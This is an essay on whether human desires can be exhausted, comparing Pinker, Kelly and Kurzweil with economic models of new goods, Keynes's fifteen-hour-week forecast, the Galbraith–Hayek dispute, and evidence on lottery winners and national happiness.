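The argument that evolution is too slow seems right over a thousand years. The claim about genetic engineering is a guess about attitudes, and Pinker says only that a redesign of human nature is "far from certain". Even if he is right on both points, it doesn't follow that people will run out of wants, because a motive can last forever without being satisfied. Curiosity is the clearest case. Pinker expects science to remain "a perennial source of enchantment", and he thinks people will endlessly ponder why the universe exists.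 Ten fixed motives could therefore keep someone wishing for a lifetime if even one of them can never be fully satisfied. In the essay, Pinker objects to the idea that future desires will be foreign to us. He gives no support to the idea that they will end, and his remarks in *Enlightenment Now* suggest he doesn't think they will.

### A video call, an antibiotic and an electric guitar

Whether Pinker's objection succeeds depends on whether new inventions create new desires or only new ways to satisfy old ones. One way to check is to imagine that the genie grants the older wish directly, without the invention, and ask whether anyone would still want the invention.

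A caveman whose daughter has an infected wound wants her to live. An antibiotic would be a new means to that old end, although he could never have named it. If the genie healed her with a touch, he would have no use for the tablets. Removing a tumour from the gut through the navel, one of Kelly's own examples of things we never imagined doing 150 years ago, is also a new means to an old end, because the patient wants to be rid of the tumour.

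The video call is a less clear case. A man whose brother has gone to live beyond the mountains may wish he could see his face and hear his voice. He has described a video call, though he has no idea how one could work. If Pinker is right that people long for company in person, the call is only a second-best way to satisfy an older desire, and the man would be happier if the genie brought his brother to him. If everyone could have that wish granted, most of the demand for video calls would disappear. Some would remain, because people also like to talk to friends on several continents at once, or to see a relative for ten minutes without hosting him.

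The desire to play the electric guitar, by contrast, is not covered by any older wish. The genie can give a would-be guitarist admiration, the company of a band and the pleasure of music on any instrument that existed before electricity. The caveman might have had some of this himself, since people were making bone flutes about 40,000 years ago. The would-be guitarist would probably enjoy all of it and still want the electric guitar, because she wants to make that particular sound with her own hands.

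Pinker could reply that she likes the sound because of ears and emotions she inherited, and that the caveman might have liked it too. This plausibly explains where her desire came from, but it doesn't show that anyone had the desire before. Similarly, children can learn Finnish because they inherit an ability to learn languages, but this doesn't show that cavemen spoke Finnish.

### Counting desires

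These answers depend on whether one counts basic motives or specific wants. Suppose a specific want pairs one motive with one thing that serves it. With ten motives and fifty known things, a person can have at most 500 specific wants. If inventors raise the number of things to 100,000, the maximum rises to a million, but there are still only ten motives. Much of the apparent disagreement between Pinker and Kelly disappears because Pinker is counting motives when he says that human nature is constant, while Kelly is counting the wants that particular inventions bring.

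Either side can also win the argument by choosing a convenient way to count desires, but this shows nothing useful about abundance. One side can treat everything a person wants as part of a single desire that life should go well, so that no invention could ever produce a new desire. The other can count wanting to read tomorrow's newspaper as a different desire from wanting to read today's, so that people form new desires every morning for reasons that have little to do with technology.

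The genie's test is better because it measures how much people would miss the invention, not just whether they would. If someone would trade her guitar for a good lute with only slight regret, her new desire hardly matters, but it matters a great deal if she would feel she had lost the best thing in her life. The expansion view is interesting only if people whose older wishes have come true would still miss enough inventions this badly, and counting new products can't show whether they would.

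Kelly gives reasons to expect that such gaps will keep appearing. He thinks that, for a long time to come, only humans will be able to decide what humans want to do. But he adds that earlier inventions inspire our desires, "making this a circular question". If engineers build what people say they want, the result changes what people would say next time. Once search engines existed, for instance, people found a thousand new things to ask of them. In terms of the earlier sum about the genie, he is suggesting that each granted wish leads on average to at least one more, and he describes finding new work for robots as "a task that will never be finished". He supports this with striking examples but no count of how many new wishes follow from granted ones. His examples are also all inventions that created new wants, while other inventions have ended wants. Hardly anyone now wishes for protection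 from smallpox, because vaccination eradicated the disease.

### Whether the basic motives can change

So far the expansion view has conceded to Pinker that basic motives stay the same. Kelly and Kurzweil each deny this, in different ways.

In *Robots Will Make Us Better Humans* (2022), an essay on his blog The Technium, Kelly accepts that most human behaviour is ancient and unchanged, "but not all". He points out that cooking acted as an external stomach, which altered our ancestors' teeth and jaws and helped their brains grow. More recently, in his view, cities and laws have widened people's concern from the clan to the tribe, the nation and, lately, other species. He had also told Myers's audience that we are not the same people who came out of Africa, citing brain scans in Peru that showed differences between people who could read and people who could not.

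The examples of cooking and reading are weak replies to Pinker. Cooking affected humans over a very long time, which is the condition Pinker sets for a change in human biology. Learning to read does change a person, but Pinker agrees that it is hard and unnatural, and a new skill need not bring a new basic motive.

Concern for other species is a better candidate. A woman who gives money to protect whales she will never see wants something that few people wanted ten thousand years ago. Pinker lists sympathy as an emotion, so he can say that this is an old emotion with a wider range of objects. Even so, her desire passes the genie's test, because the genie could make everyone in her family healthy and happy without satisfying it. Her case also suggests that the expansion view overstates the role of inventions. She may have come to care about whales through an argument or a film, and a caveman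 might have come to care about wolves in a similar way.

Kurzweil's reply is more radical, because he thinks people will rebuild their minds. In the essay on the year 3000, Pinker calls a world in which we merge with our computers preposterous and says such fantasies give people the creeps. Kurzweil (2005) forecasts almost exactly that merger in *The Singularity Is Near*, and says that by the middle of this century humans will be able to "expand their thinking without limit". If he is right, Pinker's premise that human nature will stay constant is false, and future desires could be as foreign as the caveman argument suggests.

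In his story of the bored gambler, Kurzweil said only that people's capacity for good things might change. In the interview with Hamilton, he adds that people are not psychologically equipped to live for five hundred years. In their present form, he says, they would grow bored with their own level of intelligence and experience, so they would have to expand both. This reply seems to matter more to him than to most people, since according to *Machines of Loving Grace* he told an audience in 2024 that someone there would "absolutely" live that long.

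However, the power to alter minds could equally support the exhaustion view. An article in Washington Monthly considers a computer in the brain that could change a person's desires in any conceivable way. The article notes that non-satiation would no longer hold, because people could set themselves to a "bliss point" of perfect satisfaction. A machine that can widen someone's interests can presumably also remove them. Whether people would choose to widen or remove their interests depends on what they value before the change. Kurzweil expects expansion because he believes the real purpose of life is to create and appreciate knowledge. An Epicurean with the same machine might use it to stop wanting anything beyond bread, water and conversation.

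It is also unclear whether an altered mind's wishes would be evidence about human desire. Kurzweil's book quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who says that a mind must grow if it is to live indefinitely, and asks what fellow feeling the grown mind could have with "the soul that it was originally". Vinge adds that the later being would be everything the original was, and vastly more. But if it has little in common with the original, its endless wants would be no more evidence that human desire is endless than a human's love of opera is evidence about apes. The caveman is a bad model for this case because he has roughly the same brain as a person today and differs from us mostly in knowledge. A mind a million times more powerful would differ from ours in more than knowledge, so Kurzweil's forecast needs support other than the caveman example.

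### What the caveman would want if he knew

The caveman's story is persuasive partly because it conflates three claims about something like an antibiotic or a novel: the caveman could not have named it, he would not have wanted it, and he would want it once he knew it.

The caveman could not have named an antibiotic or a novel because he lacked the ideas and words for them. That does not settle whether he wanted either. He did want something that would stop a wound from festering, and in that sense he wanted an antibiotic without knowing what one was.

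Whether he would have wanted the thing depends on the interests he already has. If the genie gives him the tablets and explains what they do, he will immediately want them for his daughter. If it gives him a novel, he will probably burn it as fuel. So only the novel is a thing he could not have named and would not have wanted.

That he would want it once he knew it is a prediction about a change in him, and the size of the change varies. For the tablets, a minute's explanation is enough. For the novel, he would first have to learn to read, and Kelly thinks it takes ten or fifteen years to train a literate mind. The man who finally asks for another novel would have different habits and interests from the man in the cave. (If the genie told him the story aloud by the fire, he might enjoy it that same evening. Pinker thinks people still enjoy Shakespeare and the myths of distant cultures because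 human obsessions are universal.)

Nobody can run this experiment on a caveman, but Kelly offers indirect evidence. As a young man he travelled through remote Himalayan villages that had almost no metal. The people there seemed content, more so than the people in his own suburb, yet they were leaving for the city as fast as they could. He also points out that anyone who wants to live as people did 50,000 years ago could sell everything, fly to Brazil and be doing so within thirty hours, but very few people do. Kurzweil says something similar in an oral history for the American Foundation for the Blind: few people would really want to go back two hundred years, when life expectancy was thirty-seven and there were no antibiotics.

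These choices show that people who know modern life mostly prefer it. They don't show how much the new desires contribute to that preference, because anyone who goes back to the cave gives up antibiotics as well as guitars. A person might refuse to go back just to keep the medicine, which serves a wish the caveman already had. A better test would let people keep the medicine and give up most of the rest.

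The Amish, whom Kelly also discusses, come somewhat closer to this. Their communities limit the technology they use but pay their members' medical bills. Their young people may live for a while as outsiders do, with what Kelly sums up as sex, drugs and rock 'n' roll, and most still come back. So not everyone who gets to know a new thing goes on wanting it more than the life they had before. This evidence is far from conclusive, since those who stay away lose the support of a close community. Those who return also give up opportunities, and Kelly stresses that an Amish man can't become a mathematician or play in a symphony orchestra.

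Kurzweil adds in the same oral history that if someone could explain the present to people of two hundred years ago, they might think it crazy to have taken the risks we have taken, including weapons that killed a hundred million people in two world wars. They might have rejected modern technology despite its benefits, although few people who live with it now would undo it. Both groups would know the relevant facts in outline, so appealing to informed desire doesn't immediately settle whose verdict should count. That depends on whether living with antibiotics, novels and bombs teaches people something about what they wanted all along or changes what they want.

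## Satiation and new goods in economics

Economics textbooks often begin with the claim that wants are unlimited and resources are limited. Taken as psychology, this would settle the dispute in favour of the expansion view, but economists need only a much weaker claim. They study choice under scarcity, and a resource is scarce when using it for one purpose means giving up another that somebody values. If a village has two fields to plough by Friday and its only tractor can finish just one in time, it has an economic problem, even if the villagers would want nothing more once they had ploughed both.

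The formal assumption, non-satiation, has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, people always prefer more of any good, which is plainly false of some goods, such as soup. Economists usually need only the weak form, local non-satiation, which assumes that whatever a person has, they would prefer some slightly different collection of goods, perhaps one with less soup and more time off. This implies that people spend their whole budget, if savings count as spending on later goods. Someone with money left over could afford any small change to what they had chosen, including one they would prefer, so they would not have made that choice. Economists use this result to prove that, under ideal conditions, competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off.

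The assumption of nonsatiation implies very little about human greed. A nun who would give any extra money to a hospital satisfies it as fully as a man who wants a third yacht. An Epicurean violates it only if he has no use for more money, even as a gift to a friend. Economists also need the assumption to hold only for things people could afford, so its success in describing shoppers is not evidence about someone who could have anything.

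The typical economic model also implicitly assumes that the set of goods never changes, as the American economist Paul Romer pointed out in *New Goods, Old Theory, and the Welfare Costs of Trade Restrictions* (1993). Such models therefore predict only a small loss from a tariff, roughly the square of the tariff rate, so that a 10 per cent tariff costs about 1 per cent. Omitting new goods is more serious for satiation, because people can have enough of every existing good and still want a new one.

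### Keynes's forecast

*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), by the British economist John Maynard Keynes, contains the most famous economic prediction that people would soon have enough. Keynes wrote it early in the Great Depression, when many people thought that the progress of the nineteenth century was over. He argued that they were mistaking the temporary problems of a growing economy for decline.

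Keynes based his case for growth on history. He thought that from about 2000 BC to AD 1700, the average person's standard of living had at best doubled in good periods, with no lasting rise. Then, as capital accumulated and inventions multiplied, living standards in Europe and the United States rose about fourfold despite huge population growth. Capital that grows at 2 per cent a year multiplies about seven times in a century, and he put the growth of technical efficiency at more than 1 per cent a year. He predicted that by 2030 the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. Machines might put people out of work faster than employers found new uses for labour, but he expected this "technological unemployment" to be temporary.

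Keynes divided needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of others, but they feel relative needs only if satisfying those needs makes them feel superior. He conceded that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise with the general level. But he thought that people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they would rather devote their further energies to "non-economic purposes".

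This is a much milder kind of satiation than the exhaustion view requires. A woman may gladly accept a second coat as a present and still not think it worth another day of work. Keynes needed only the value of extra goods to fall below the value of the time it takes to earn them, which is compatible with non-satiation.

Keynes concluded that, without important wars or population growth, humanity could solve, or nearly solve, its economic problem within a hundred years. He thought "the old Adam" in people would leave them discontented without some work, so he suggested sharing out what remained in three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week. People often misread that figure as the amount of work needed to supply everyone's needs. He also expected morals to change. Once accumulating wealth had lost its social importance, people would regard the love of money as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity",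 but for another century they would have to keep treating avarice as a virtue because it was useful.

### What happened to income and hours

Bibow (2023), in *Towards the Affluent Society*, distinguishes three trends in Keynes's essay: growth through technology and capital, a gradual shift of life away from work, and a change in the code of morals. In *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair* (2024), Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, estimates that average real income per head in rich countries has risen about fivefold since 1930, from $5,000 to $25,000 in 1990 dollars. But he finds that full-time hours have fallen only from about 50 a week to about 40.

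Keynes had some reason to expect a larger fall. The American full-time week had shrunk from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and another drop of that size would bring it to 25 by 2030. Full-time hours leave out long holidays, part-time jobs and retirement, which account for much of the new leisure. In the mid-2020s the average American worked about 1,800 hours a year and the average German worker a little over 1,300, or roughly 35 and 26 hours a week over the whole year. The German figure is still far above the fifteen hours Keynes forecast, but it is closer than the standard forty-hour week.

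On Skidelsky's figures, a worker who earns five times the 1930 income in 40 hours could earn the 1930 income in eight. Almost nobody does this, and people went on working nearly as long as before. Skidelsky offers several explanations, the first being that Keynes's own conditions were not met, since the world has had both a population explosion and a world war. This doesn't explain much, because wars and population growth would have upset the forecast by keeping people poor, and incomes in rich countries rose about as much as Keynes expected.

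Skidelsky's second explanation is human insatiability. He says that Keynes ignored relative wants, in which one person wants something because another has it, and that constant advertising intensifies them. Relative wants are in fact one of Keynes's two classes of need, though he seems to have underestimated how much of people's work would go into satisfying them. Insatiability alone also can't explain why Germans work so much less than Americans, since Germans are presumably no less envious and produce nearly as much per hour. Taxes, unions and holiday laws are likelier causes of that gap.

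Skidelsky also says Keynes overlooked jobs as a source of identity. Again, Keynes partly recognized this, but he thought three hours of work a day would be enough for most people.

The last of Skidelsky's explanations is distribution. Keynes assumed that everyone would share the gains from efficiency, but many people now work longer than they want to in order to keep what they have. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* puts particular weight on this, noting that the well-off took most of the gains in productivity after the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. Distribution explains well why a cleaner on low pay works full time, but it explains less well why a surgeon or lawyer who could live very comfortably on two days' work a week works five.

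New goods might explain part of the surgeon's behaviour. Keynes asked readers to imagine his sevenfold increase in capital "in terms of material things—houses, transport, and the like". A family in 1930 with seven times as much of everything then on sale might well have chosen more leisure. Their grandchildren could also buy foreign holidays by air, hip replacements and home computers.

### A model in which people tire of every good

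A simple model shows how people could have enough of each thing and still value more income. It is only an illustration, with a formula chosen for convenience. Suppose there are n goods, all at a price of 1, and that the value of each follows the single-good curve 1 − e^(−x), where x is the amount consumed. A person with income y does best to spend equally on all of them, because moving money from a good they have plenty of to one they have little of always helps. They therefore buy y/n of each, and the total value is

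U = n(1 − e^(−y/n)).

| Income | 1 good | 10 goods | 100 goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 63.2 |

With ten goods, raising income from 10 to 100 increases U only from 6.3 to almost 10, its maximum. With a hundred goods, the same raise increases U from 9.5 to 63. The value of one more unit of income is e^(−y/n), where y is income and n is the number of goods. At an income of 100, that is about 0.00005 with ten goods and 0.37 with a hundred, so inventing ninety more goods makes extra money about eight thousand times as valuable to the same person.

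Variety can't do this alone. U can never exceed n or y, so a person with an income of 10 gets less than 10 even from a million goods. If income and the number of goods both double, U doubles too. In the survey *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) expects AI to help firms cut costs and increase output, and to create new products and services. In this model, cheaper production would raise y and new products would raise n, and people need both to keep their gains from dwindling.

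The model also suggests an answer to the puzzle about hours. Suppose each unit of work pays w and takes away leisure worth one unit of U. The worker continues until the last unit of work is only just worth doing, when w·e^(−wh/n) = 1, where h is the amount of work. This gives h = (n/w) ln w. With ten goods and pay of 10, the worker does 2.3 units of work. If pay rises fivefold and the number of goods stays at ten, work falls by two-thirds, to 0.8 units, which is close to what Keynes expected. If the number of goods also rises fivefold, work increases to 3.9 units. For work to fall by a fifth, as in Skidelsky's figures, the number of goods has to rise from ten to about 24. A modest growth in variety could therefore have been enough to keep people at work, but this is not evidence that it was, since a taste for status or a fear of idleness could produce the same hours.

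The result depends heavily on the assumption that the hundredth good can be worth as much to people as the first. If each new good had only half the ceiling of the one before, the total would stay below twice the first good's ceiling, however many goods arrived. If the ceilings were instead 1 for the first good, a half for the second, a third for the third and so on, the total would have no limit, but the first million goods would bring it only to about 14. So even an endless supply of new products might not keep improving life at a worthwhile rate.

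### Any number of horses

The economist Philip Trammell argues for a model of this kind in a talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*. He imagines a society, which he calls the Golden Horde after the Mongol kingdom, whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that more horses make people better off, but only up to a limit. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with any number of horses and nothing else. If a single quantity called consumption determines how well off people are, the American's consumption must be greater than infinity, which makes no sense.

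One might object that a man with a million horses would feel like Genghis Khan. Trammell replies that this would be a benefit of rank. To remove it, he imagines multiplying everyone's horses equally, so that the man with a million is still middle class. Trammell's intuition is that the American is still better off than he is.

He then criticises a common method of valuing new products. The economist William Nordhaus proposed finding the income at which people would be just as content without a new product as they are with it at their present income. For a loaf twice the usual size, that income is easy to find, because people could have bought two small loaves. But there may be no number of horses for which a person would give up everything else Americans can buy. In that case, no correction to the inflation rate will let us measure the two societies on the same scale.

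Trammell's formula differs slightly from the one above. In his version, x units of a good are worth (1 − x^(1−a))/(a − 1), or zero if x is below 1, where a is a number greater than 1 that sets how quickly people tire of the good. With a = 2, for example, one or more units are worth 1 − 1/x. The value of each good stays below 1/(a − 1), and the total value of n goods stays below n/(a − 1), a limit that rises with n. He assumes that all goods have the same price and that the consumer is rich enough to buy some of each.

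The crucial assumption is that the goods are poor substitutes for one another. Since Romer's 1990 work on growth, economists have often included new products in their models, but usually as good substitutes. In one standard version, a person confined to half the goods is just as well off with four times as much of each, and enough of a single good, such as horses, can make up for the lack of any other. In Trammell's version, no quantity of some goods fully makes up for the absence of the others. He accepts that real products include both good and poor substitutes, and counts towards n only those different enough to raise the ceiling.

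If he is right, growth could in principle improve people's lives without limit, whereas in a model with a single kind of consumption it could only bring them closer to a ceiling they may already have nearly reached. According to the abstract of his paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), economists have typically understated the benefits of growth for this reason.

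Trammell also finds some indirect support in how people save and invest. People accept much lower returns on bonds than on shares to avoid risk, which suggests that extra money quickly loses its value to them. But they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, which suggests that it doesn't. New products could explain both, because people will have more to buy later. In his model, the interest rate equals people's impatience plus a times the growth of consumption per good. Suppose the interest rate exceeds impatience by 2 percentage points and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. An economist who ignored new products would infer that a is 1. But if the range of goods grows by 1.5 per cent a year, consumption per good grows by only 0.5 per cent, and a is 4.

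Trammell acknowledges that new products are not the only possible explanation for this evidence. People might also save because they expect their neighbours to get richer, or because they expect to develop expensive habits. These explanations fit the same behaviour but have very different implications for welfare. Someone who will need more money in thirty years only to keep up with his neighbours, for example, can't expect that money to make his life better than it is now.

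### Measuring what new goods add

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) try to estimate, without relying on a list of goods, how much better off people have become. They start from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much money people accept to run small risks of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they are valuing a statistical life at $10 million. That sum depends on how good people expect the rest of their lives to be and on how much an extra dollar is worth to them. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to estimate how fast that value of an extra dollar has fallen. Lifetime utility, their measure of how good the rest of a person's life will be, then grows at the growth rate of the value of a statistical life, plus the rate of impatience, minus the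 interest rate.

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones put these at 6.0, 1 and 4.7 per cent a year in one of their main calculations. This implies that lifetime utility grew by 2.3 per cent a year, or about sevenfold over the period. Another main calculation gives a fivefold rise, while the conventional method, which assumes that the relationship between consumption and utility never changes, shows utility only about doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods raised the ceiling on utility.

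The estimate depends heavily on the interest rate used. If the right rate is 4 percentage points above that on Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in the sevenfold calculation, it fell by 0.5 per cent a year between 1980 and 2024, a period that brought home computers, the internet and the smartphone. The measure also includes longer lives, cleaner air and greater freedom, so a rise need not come from new products.

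Estimates for particular products vary too. In *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, Diewert and Feenstra (2019) calculated what shoppers gained from new frozen juices. Using the same sales data, they found that one common formula for preferences gave gains about five times as large as another. When estimates for frozen juice differ this much, it is hard to have much confidence in a figure for everything invented since 1940.

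Evidence on spending shows that variety matters, but it does not show how much variety is worth. In *The Extensive Margin of Aggregate Consumption Demand*, Michelacci, Paciello and Pozzi attribute about half of the change in total American spending on non-durable goods to changes in which products households buy, mostly because the rate at which households add products varies. But a product that is new to a household may already have been on the market, and buying it need not reflect a new kind of desire, as when someone switches to a more expensive brand of yoghurt.

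Trammell and Jones's most vivid example is the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich and died of an infection in 1836. No quantity of the goods then on sale could have given him what a cheap antibiotic gives people now. The example strongly supports the claim that new goods can raise the ceiling, but it gives weaker support to the expansion view, because Rothschild, like the caveman with the wounded daughter, already wanted what the drug provides. The ceiling in these models can therefore rise when inventors find new ways to satisfy old desires or when they create new desires, and both have the same effect in the formula. If most of the gains since 1940 came from satisfying old desires, they might one day run out.

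Total output is also a poor guide to how many important wants are still unmet. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food and grows by 5 per cent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by 1 per cent a year. As people tire of extra food, they shift their spending to music, and measured growth falls towards 1 per cent. People have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and music as well, but measured output is eventually lower than it would have been if nobody had invented quartets.

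In another of Trammell's examples, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but new ones keep appearing. He compares them to books. Anyone can now open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so people spend their money on new books instead. Each good has the same curve as in the model above, 1 − e^(−x), and people's total utility rises by one unit per period forever. They always have more than enough of the goods that were once scarce and spend their whole budget on the newest ones, while measured growth stays constant. Trammell concludes that robots able to make everything could bring a huge increase in prosperity without a matching increase in measured growth, or a huge increase in measured growth without a matching increase in prosperity, so slow measured growth would not prove that people had run out of wants.

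How fast the ceiling rises depends on how fast new goods arrive. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2025) proposes that a constant number of new goods per unit of time can sustain long-run growth, as an alternative to theories that need exponential increases in the quantity, quality or variety of output. If each new good is as valuable as the last, a constant flow raises the ceiling by the same amount every year. Improvement can then continue forever, but each year's gain is a smaller fraction of what people already have.

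### Galbraith and Hayek on wants that people learn

All these models count a new good as a gain to anyone who wants it and gets it. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith challenged this in *The Affluent Society* (1958), arguing that in a rich country production creates many of the wants it satisfies, passively when people see what others have and deliberately through advertising. He called this the dependence effect. He thought a want that would not exist without the production that satisfies it can't be urgent, so meeting it is not a strong reason to produce more. He concluded that rich societies should put less effort into private goods and more into public services.

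The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He accepted almost entirely Galbraith's premise that people learn most of their wants. People are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, he wrote, and learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But he argued that this doesn't make learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen was not "original with myself". Schools even try to create a taste for literature, sometimes with the help of writers. By Galbraith's reasoning, Hayek argued, all literature, music and painting would have little value.

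Hayek also thought that Keynes's two classes of need leave out most of what people want. Someone can want to read *Emma* without wanting to feel superior to her neighbours, and she would not have this desire if nobody had written novels. If needs like hers are neither absolute nor relative, Keynes could have been right that people would soon satisfy their absolute needs but wrong that only rivalry would keep them wanting more.

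Hayek's argument shows that learned wants aren't necessarily unimportant, but it doesn't show that they are important. He chose his example, literature, carefully. Galbraith has a stronger argument if he compares people's overall situations with and without a want, instead of asking where the want came from. A girl who learns to love novels and has a library is better off than if she had never heard of them. A man who buys a whitening kit because an advertisement made him ashamed of his teeth may only be back where he started, even though he also learned a want and satisfied it.

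To include this in the model, suppose that hearing of each new good subtracts d from everyone's total, whether or not they buy it, because they now feel its absence or must work to avoid seeming backward. The total is then n(1 − e^(−y/n)) − dn. At an income of 100, going from ten goods to a hundred raises the total from 5 to 13 if d is 0.5, but lowers it from 3 to −7 if d is 0.7. If d is 1, owning plenty of a good can at most restore what people lost by hearing of it, which is the situation Galbraith feared. In Hayek's examples, d is close to zero, and new wants count as progress once people can satisfy them.

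Shopping data can't reveal d, because people in this model can't avoid the loss by refusing to buy, so they buy the same things whatever its value. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, studies a real case of this kind. People who stay off social media may be excluded, so a product's existence can make them worse off even if they never use it. Standard measures of welfare take everyone else's consumption as given, so they miss this loss. A teenager who is eager to join Instagram prefers being on it to being the only one off it, but she may still prefer that it didn't exist.

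Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point if producers could deliberately determine what consumers want. He denied that they can, because each seller is only one influence among many. Rival firms pull the buyer in different directions, and friends have more influence than any of them. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo 2018) argues that AI increases firms' influence over what people want, beginning with targeted advertising. Pueyo describes an extreme thought experiment in which people become addicted to both consumption and work, but he also cites research by Molinari and Turino in which advertising leads to longer working hours and lower wages. If they are right, advertising may be one reason why Keynes's fifteen-hour week never came. Hayek's argument assumes that buyers can compare many competing offers, and it would be much weaker if a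 single system decided which offers each buyer saw.

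## Whether people who get more become more satisfied

People's purchases can't show whether a new want has left them better off or only back where they started, so psychologists and economists have tried to find out by asking them. They ask people either to rate their lives as a whole, usually from 0 to 10, or to say how they feel now or felt yesterday. The answers can differ, since a surgeon having a bad week may feel tired and irritable and still rate her life at 9. Neither kind of question measures what people still want.

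### Lottery winners

Winning a lottery is about the closest thing researchers can study to having a wish granted, although it provides only money. In *Lottery winners and accident victims*, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) compared 22 major winners with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the people who had not won, and they took significantly less pleasure in a series of everyday events.

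The study became the standard illustration of hedonic adaptation, the tendency of feelings to return towards their earlier level after a gain or a loss. Brickman and colleagues expected two processes to operate. The first is contrast, which makes a good breakfast seem dull beside the memory of winning a fortune. The second is habituation, in which the pleasures the money buys wear off with repetition, as winning did for Kurzweil's gambler.

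The study's sample of 22 winners is far too small to justify its reputation. With groups of that size, researchers have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.85 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread), which would be a very large effect. The researchers also interviewed the winners only after their wins, so they could not measure whether anyone's happiness rose and then fell back.

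Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) ran a much better test in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*. They collected answers from 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They grouped the players so that, within each group, chance alone had determined the size of the prize, and they published their analysis plan before they received the answers. The invitation letter didn't mention lotteries, so that winners would not feel they had to report being happy.

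An after-tax prize of $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 of a standard deviation, or about 0.07 of a point on the scale from 0 to 10. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, $500,000 adds about a third of a point. The gain did not fade. Among people who had won at least 11 years before the survey, the estimate was slightly higher, at 0.058, though early winners may have differed from later ones in other ways. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller, and Lindqvist and colleagues could not distinguish them from zero. (Their happiness question asked how happy people were "all things considered", so it is only a rough guide to daily feelings.)

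The two lottery studies conflict less than they seem to. The Swedish study's estimates imply that a $500,000 prize raises life satisfaction by about 0.19 of a standard deviation. Brickman would have needed roughly 460 winners and 460 non-winners to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that small. He could easily have found no effect even if his winners had gained as much as the Swedish winners did.

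Most of the Swedish winners' gain in life satisfaction seems to come from how they felt about their finances. When Lindqvist and colleagues controlled for financial satisfaction, the estimated effect on life satisfaction fell by 73 per cent. They could rule out equally large effects on satisfaction with health, friends, relatives or home. Among the main outcomes, only the effect on financial satisfaction appeared to shrink over time. Winners may have spent some of the money or come to expect more. Coming to expect more would be a kind of adaptation, but it did not cancel the gain in life satisfaction.

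### Countries that grow richer

In 1974, the American economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that decades of economic growth in the United States had produced no clear rise in average happiness, although richer people tended to report being happier than poorer ones. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. Adaptation could explain it, and so could comparison with other people, since someone whose neighbours get richer at the same rate is no better off relative to them.

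Other writers turned this into a different claim, that income stops mattering once people have met their basic needs, which they put at anything from $8,000 to $25,000 a year per head. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, looked for such a threshold in surveys from 155 countries with more than 95 per cent of the world's population. Even among countries above $15,000 per head, a doubling of income went with a rise of about 0.47 of a standard deviation in how people rated their lives, compared with 0.17 among poorer countries. Several other surveys gave less precise results, but Stevenson and Wolfers found no convincing sign of satiation in any of them and concluded that, if a satiation point exists, "we are yet to reach it".

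This is strong evidence against the threshold, but it doesn't refute Easterlin, who, as Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge, never claimed there was one. He argued that economic growth doesn't raise a country's average happiness over time, at any level of income. Comparing Denmark with Bangladesh in a single year can't settle that, because the two countries differ in much besides income, including how much people trust one another. Stevenson and Wolfers base their claim that satisfaction rises as economies grow on their other work.

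*Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) provides newer evidence about change over time. It uses four rounds of the European Social Survey between 2006 and 2023, with about 178,000 respondents in 33 countries. When a country's income per head was above its own average for the period, its people tended to report higher life satisfaction and better feelings over the past week, measured by how often they had been happy, enjoyed life, or felt sad or depressed. Earlier studies had mostly found little connection between national income and feelings, which Fors Connolly and colleagues attribute partly to cruder questions that allowed only "yes" or "no".

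Easterlin's defenders can reasonably reply that the period includes the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and that people may feel worse in a slump and recover afterwards without gaining anything from long-run growth. Easterlin and his co-author Kelsey O'Connor studied ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018 and found no significant relationship between long-run growth and happiness. Where happiness did improve, they credited generous welfare states with most of the improvement. In the newer data, too, the correlations over time for Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom were negative or close to zero. With at most four observations for each country, those figures are weak evidence for either side, so the dispute over long-run growth remains open. But it has become harder to maintain that a country's income affects only how people judge their lives and not how they feel.

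### What a doubling of income adds

Nearly all these researchers plot satisfaction against the logarithm of income. If y is income and S is satisfaction, the relationship is

S = a + b ln y,

where a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Doubling income changes S by b ln(2y) − b ln y, which is b ln 2. The original income has dropped out, so each doubling adds the same amount whether it starts from $10,000 or $100,000.

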